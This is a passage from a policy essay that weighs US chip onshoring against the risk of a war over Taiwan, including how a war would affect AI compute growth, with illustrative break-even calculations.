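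A halt would also meet resistance if the fabs stayed in Taiwan. Chipmaking is a far larger part of Taiwan's economy than of America's, so a halt would hurt Taiwan more, and its government would probably fight it harder. But a worldwide halt would need both countries to agree, and TSMC will keep most of its advanced production in Taiwan. Onshoring would therefore strengthen the American chip lobby while leaving the Taiwanese one in place.

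Barnett thinks company influence is reversible, but that control over chip production would be hard to regain once production had spread too widely to track. If he is right, safety advocates should worry more about chipmaking machines in countries that would refuse inspections than about the extra lobbying that comes with fabs in Arizona.

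## Taiwan: the risk of war and the effect of a war on AI development

Moving chip production out of Taiwan could change both the likelihood of a war over the island and the damage a war would do to the chip supply. Supporters of onshoring mostly talk about the damage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do when they warn of an invasion, while critics in Taiwan worry more about the likelihood. The two effects need to be assessed separately because fabs in Arizona could reduce the damage from a war but also make one more likely.

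### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an attack. In one version, China holds back because its own industries need the chips; in the other, because the United States needs them and would fight to keep them. American fabs weaken the second version but hardly affect the first, since Chinese companies would still buy from Taiwan. Export controls weaken the first version more, because China has less to lose from a war if it already can't legally buy the best chips.

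The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) relies on the second version, arguing that Taiwan's chipmaking gives the United States a strong interest in the island's security. Another commentary from the Washington think tank says that the shield substantially raises the risks of attacking Taiwan, though it doesn't make the island invincible.

The case against the silicon shield is that Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons. In *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* (2023), a working group of the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society concluded that chips "do not weigh heavily in Beijing's calculus". History gives this some support, since China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and its schools teach the century before 1949 as a time of humiliation in which foreign powers took Chinese territory. But this shows only that chips aren't why China wants Taiwan.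 China could still hesitate to invade because of the harm a war would do to it, and outsiders can't see how Beijing weighs that harm against its political aims.

It is also uncertain whether the United States would defend Taiwan if it didn't need Taiwan's chips. It had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1954 to 1979, so it once had other reasons to do so. The law that followed commits it to supplying defensive weapons but doesn't commit it to fight. The Hoover Institution group thought that any decision to fight should rest on shared values and regional security, and that a good test of American chip policy is whether access to Taiwan's chips would still sway that decision. Their view of what the United States should do is weak evidence of what a president would do.

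Dependence might also make the United States less willing to fight, since a war could destroy the fabs it relies on. In Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the related argument that the United States can only counter Beijing's threats effectively by making half of its own chips. He was promoting his own plan, but his reasoning is sound, if incomplete. If the United States could manage without Taiwan's chips for a while, China would have less power to intimidate it.

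Onshoring could reduce another possible motive for war. Yadav (2025), in *DeepSeek and Taiwan*, argues that China wouldn't invade to get chips, because the fabs would stop working as soon as a war began. Engineers would flee, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would cut off machines and support. A commenter replied that destroying the fabs would still shrink the West's lead, which China probably cares about. If so, building fabs elsewhere would make an attack less rewarding, although Beijing might be tempted to attack before they open.

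These effects point in different directions, and nobody has measured them. At the planned pace, they are probably all small, because Taiwan will keep making most of the world's leading-edge chips for years.

### Taiwan's answer to American demands

Lutnick has described the American target in several ways. In September 2025 he proposed that Taiwan and the United States split chip production equally. In January 2026 he wanted 40% of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to move to America, and said that tariffs on Taiwan would probably rise to 100% otherwise. The Star's *Taiwan says 40% shift of chip capacity to US is 'impossible'* (2026) reports that in February he spoke of a 40% market share in leading-edge chipmaking by the end of the administration. The Stimson Center describes the goal as making enough advanced chips domestically to meet 40% of American demand.

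These targets are very different in size. If Taiwan makes 90% of the world's advanced chips and the United States uses 25%, meeting 40% of American demand at home would require making 10% of world output there, while moving 40% of Taiwan's production would mean relocating 36%. The United States surely uses more than a quarter of AI chips, so 10% is too low for them, but the correct figure would still be well below 36% unless the country used nearly all of them.

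Taiwan's vice premier and chief tariff negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, called the 40% goal "impossible". She told Washington that the industry Taiwan had built over decades couldn't be relocated, and that capacity on the island would keep growing. She also offered to expand in the United States and help it build a similar cluster of suppliers. Her argument is convincing against moving 40% of Taiwan's industry, but much weaker against meeting 40% of American demand, which companies could do by building new fabs while keeping every existing one in Taiwan.

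Taiwan has made many other concessions. Under the trade agreement of January 2026, its companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and the government promised another $250 billion in credit. In October, Taiwan's economy minister said that shipping restricted AI hardware to China would become a criminal offence (The Straits Times, *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). President Lai Ching-te presents the industry's foreign expansion as a way to make the supply chain more resilient (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain*, 2026).

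Taiwan's government keeps reminding Washington how much the United States still needs the island. In November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung wrote in Foreign Affairs that Taiwan was indispensable to American ambitions in AI. The State Department responded by praising Taiwan as a partner and welcoming TSMC's extra investment in the United States, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

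What American officials say about onshoring may do more harm than the fabs themselves. President Trump has said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, and some prominent Americans say that the island won't matter once enough production has moved. The Stimson Center commentary supports onshoring but warns that such talk undermines pro-American politicians in Taiwan and helps those who favour Beijing. *Onshoring Semiconductor Production*, Huang's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that China already tells the Taiwanese that the United States plans to hollow out their island and abandon it. If enough of them believed this, Beijing might expect less resistance. Washington could avoid much of that risk by changing what it says, without cancelling any fabs.

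### What a war would do to the chip supply

Huang cites a Bloomberg estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan could cost the world economy as much as $10 trillion, about a tenth of annual world output, mainly because companies everywhere would run short of chips.

Estimates of how long the shortage would last differ much more. *War in Taiwan and AI Timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces a podcast with a policy director from the American chip industry's trade association and Hassan Khan, who later worked in the CHIPS Act's grant office. The post predicts that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years, and that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, cites a report estimating that other companies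 would need about 20 months to catch up with TSMC.

The two figures partly measure different things, since a rival could match TSMC's technology long before it matched TSMC's output. The 15-year figure also comes without a calculation and predates the Arizona fabs.

The podcast gives better reasons for expecting a slow recovery than for its specific number. Much of TSMC's know-how is in the heads of engineers in Taiwan, who work beside teams from ASML and other suppliers. Rivals could build new fabs in a few years and still struggle to get enough working chips from each wafer. Samsung's and Intel's fabs also depend on Taiwanese inputs, so they might not run normally while TSMC was down. Even a modest shortage can do a lot of harm. The post cites a Goldman Sachs report that a 20% shortage during the pandemic affected 169 industries and cut economic growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

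AI developers would at least keep the chips they already have. A simple calculation shows how much computing power they would have after a war began. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power is 100 units and normally doubles every year, so factories would add 100 units in the next year. Suppose also that a war cuts that new supply by either 90% or 60%, production stays at the reduced level, and no chips wear out.

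| | No war | 90% of new supply lost | 60% of new supply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock after 1 year | 200 | 110 | 140 |
| Stock after 20 months | 317 | 117 | 167 |
| Delay in compute growth after 20 months | None | 17 months | 11 months |

The existing chips could therefore sustain AI at about its present scale for several years. In the worse case, though, growth would nearly stop, and it would stop completely if a tenth of the original chips failed each year. Progress in AI would probably slow less than the table suggests, because developers could switch chips from serving customers to research and would keep finding better algorithms.

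Under these assumptions, fabs outside Taiwan that cut the loss from 90% to 60% would save about six months of compute growth, but only if they were part of complete supply chains outside Taiwan. Lin says that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's AI servers, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026). He has good reason to stress this figure, but even if the share were much lower, there might not be enough servers for processors made in Arizona.

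### Taiwan's options for its own fabs

In 2023 the Bristol AI Safety Centre published a report by Yadav and Reason on what Taiwan could do to protect its chip industry, or keep it from China, during an invasion. They considered four options:

- Taiwan could destroy the fabs, or threaten to. They thought China wouldn't find the threat very credible or be much deterred by it.
- It could sabotage key equipment. They considered this more credible than demolition, but only as a last resort.
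- It could evacuate the staff whose knowledge is hardest to replace. They thought this unlikely, because someone would have to identify the right people and get them out in time, and the staff might not return.
- It could rely on sanctions and international law. They expected other countries to impose sanctions but not to keep them up for long, and they doubted that the law would stop China.

They mainly feared that China would capture TSMC and use it to overtake the United States in AI. Western developers might then take more risks to stay ahead. Two years later, in *DeepSeek and Taiwan*, Yadav had largely dropped that fear because he thought an invasion would leave the fabs useless whatever Taiwan did.

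His later view seems more plausible, given how much the fabs depend on foreign machines and support. If China can't use a captured TSMC, subsidies for onshoring do little to keep chipmaking capacity from it. Their benefit in a war would be that American fabs could keep making chips.

### Would a shortage make AI safer?

A long chip shortage would give people who want slower AI development part of what they want. The LessWrong post concludes that a war would almost certainly slow AI. An earlier forecast discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum was that an invasion would delay transformative AI by years, although one commenter objected that Samsung seemed only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two. A small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that a war would speed AI up at 18%. The argument for a speed-up is that governments would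 spend heavily on military AI.

A shortage also avoids the hardware overhang that a long ban on training could create, because few new chips would exist to pile up.

But a war would change who controls AI development and why they pursue it. If, during the war, American or Chinese leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive, the LessWrong post predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government projects, and little room for safety research or coordination. One commenter on the post feared that each country would merge its AI companies into a single project and that neither could then risk slowing down, even after finding that its systems were unsafe. Mutual inspections of chip factories, which are hard to arrange even in peacetime, would be impossible for years.

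Which side a war would favour is harder to predict. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which war and economic warfare end the American AI boom, and China's industry becomes the world leader by 2030. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes a less confident forecast. China also depends on foreign chips, and in a war the United States would stop selling to it and crack down on smuggling. The United States would also start with more chips. China's own fabs would probably keep running unless someone bombed them, so a longer war would favour China if its fabs improved faster than America's expanded. The United States would probably keep its lead through a 20-month shortage, but in a 15-year shortage the lead would depend almost entirely on who built the better replacement industry.

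China might also gain without an invasion. It could blockade Taiwan or seize a few outlying islands, and the United States might agree to loosen export controls, or even share TSMC's or ASML's technology, to end the crisis. A country with its own fabs would be under less pressure to accept such a deal. This is one of the better safety arguments for onshoring, because a crisis short of war may be more likely than an invasion.

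Safety advocates disagree about how to judge the disruption a war would cause to AI development because they disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Someone who thinks any superintelligence built in the next decade would escape human control might see several lost years of compute growth as very valuable, even if the war left its survivors distrusting each other. Someone who thinks safety depends on careful developers and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would see a war as close to the worst possible outcome, even if it delayed AI. Even the first person has no reason to want a war, because it would kill many people and could turn nuclear, and a negotiated limit on chips could slow AI without one.

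### A break-even calculation

The following illustration combines the chance of a war with the damage to supply. The numbers are invented and aren't a forecast.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of war, 90% of the supply of advanced chips is exposed to it, and a war would stop all of the exposed supply. The expected loss is 10% × 90%, or 9% of supply. If onshoring cuts exposure to 60%, the expected loss falls to 6%. If onshoring also makes war more likely, the chance of war would have to reach 15% to cancel the gain, because 15% × 60% is again 9%.

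So the chance of war would have to rise by half to cancel the gain, whatever it was to begin with. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at about 22% when the LessWrong post appeared, though the post's author thought that a bit high. A 22% chance would have to rise to 33%. If onshoring cut exposure only to 80%, a much smaller rise would be enough, such as from 10% to 11.25%.

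By this measure onshoring looks worthwhile, since few people think it would raise the chance of war by half. But the calculation counts only the harm from interrupting the supply of chips. A war would also kill people, damage the rest of the economy and probably end cooperation on AI. The next table adds these harms to the first example, measured relative to the harm of losing all advanced chips.

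| Other harm from a war, compared with losing all advanced chips | Chance of war at which onshoring stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Equal | 11.9% |
| 3 times as large | 10.8% |
| 9 times as large | 10.3% |

If the other harms are nine times as large, onshoring has to raise the chance of war by only about a third of a percentage point to do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the effect of chip fabs on Chinese military decisions that precisely. If Lutnick is right that American fabs make war slightly less likely, that reduction could likewise do more good than all the chips they save.

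Onshoring would preserve some chip supply in a war, which is a drawback for advocates who welcome a shortage because it slows AI. They could support onshoring only for other reasons, such as a lower chance of war or a stronger American position in a crisis.

Some measures could also limit the damage without moving fabs. The Hoover Institution group recommended subsidising only a modest amount of new capacity and giving companies that use chips, such as carmakers, a 25% tax credit on stocks beyond 45 days' supply. Such stockpiles could keep car factories running without affecting Taiwan's industry. Stockpiling AI chips would be awkward, because it would create a hardware overhang, a reserve of computing power that could be put to use suddenly.

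The United States could instead try to make war less likely. Huang suggests an explicit promise to defend Taiwan or more support for its armed forces. In the first example, cutting the chance of war from 10% to about 6.7% would save as much expected supply as cutting exposure from 90% to 60%, and it would also make every other harm of a war less likely. But an explicit promise could provoke Beijing, so it might not make war less likely. The Hoover Institution group wanted a strong commitment to Taiwan's defence alongside any effort to spread chipmaking to other countries. That commitment would give Beijing and the Taiwanese less reason to see new fabs in Arizona as a sign that the United States was preparing to abandon Taiwan.
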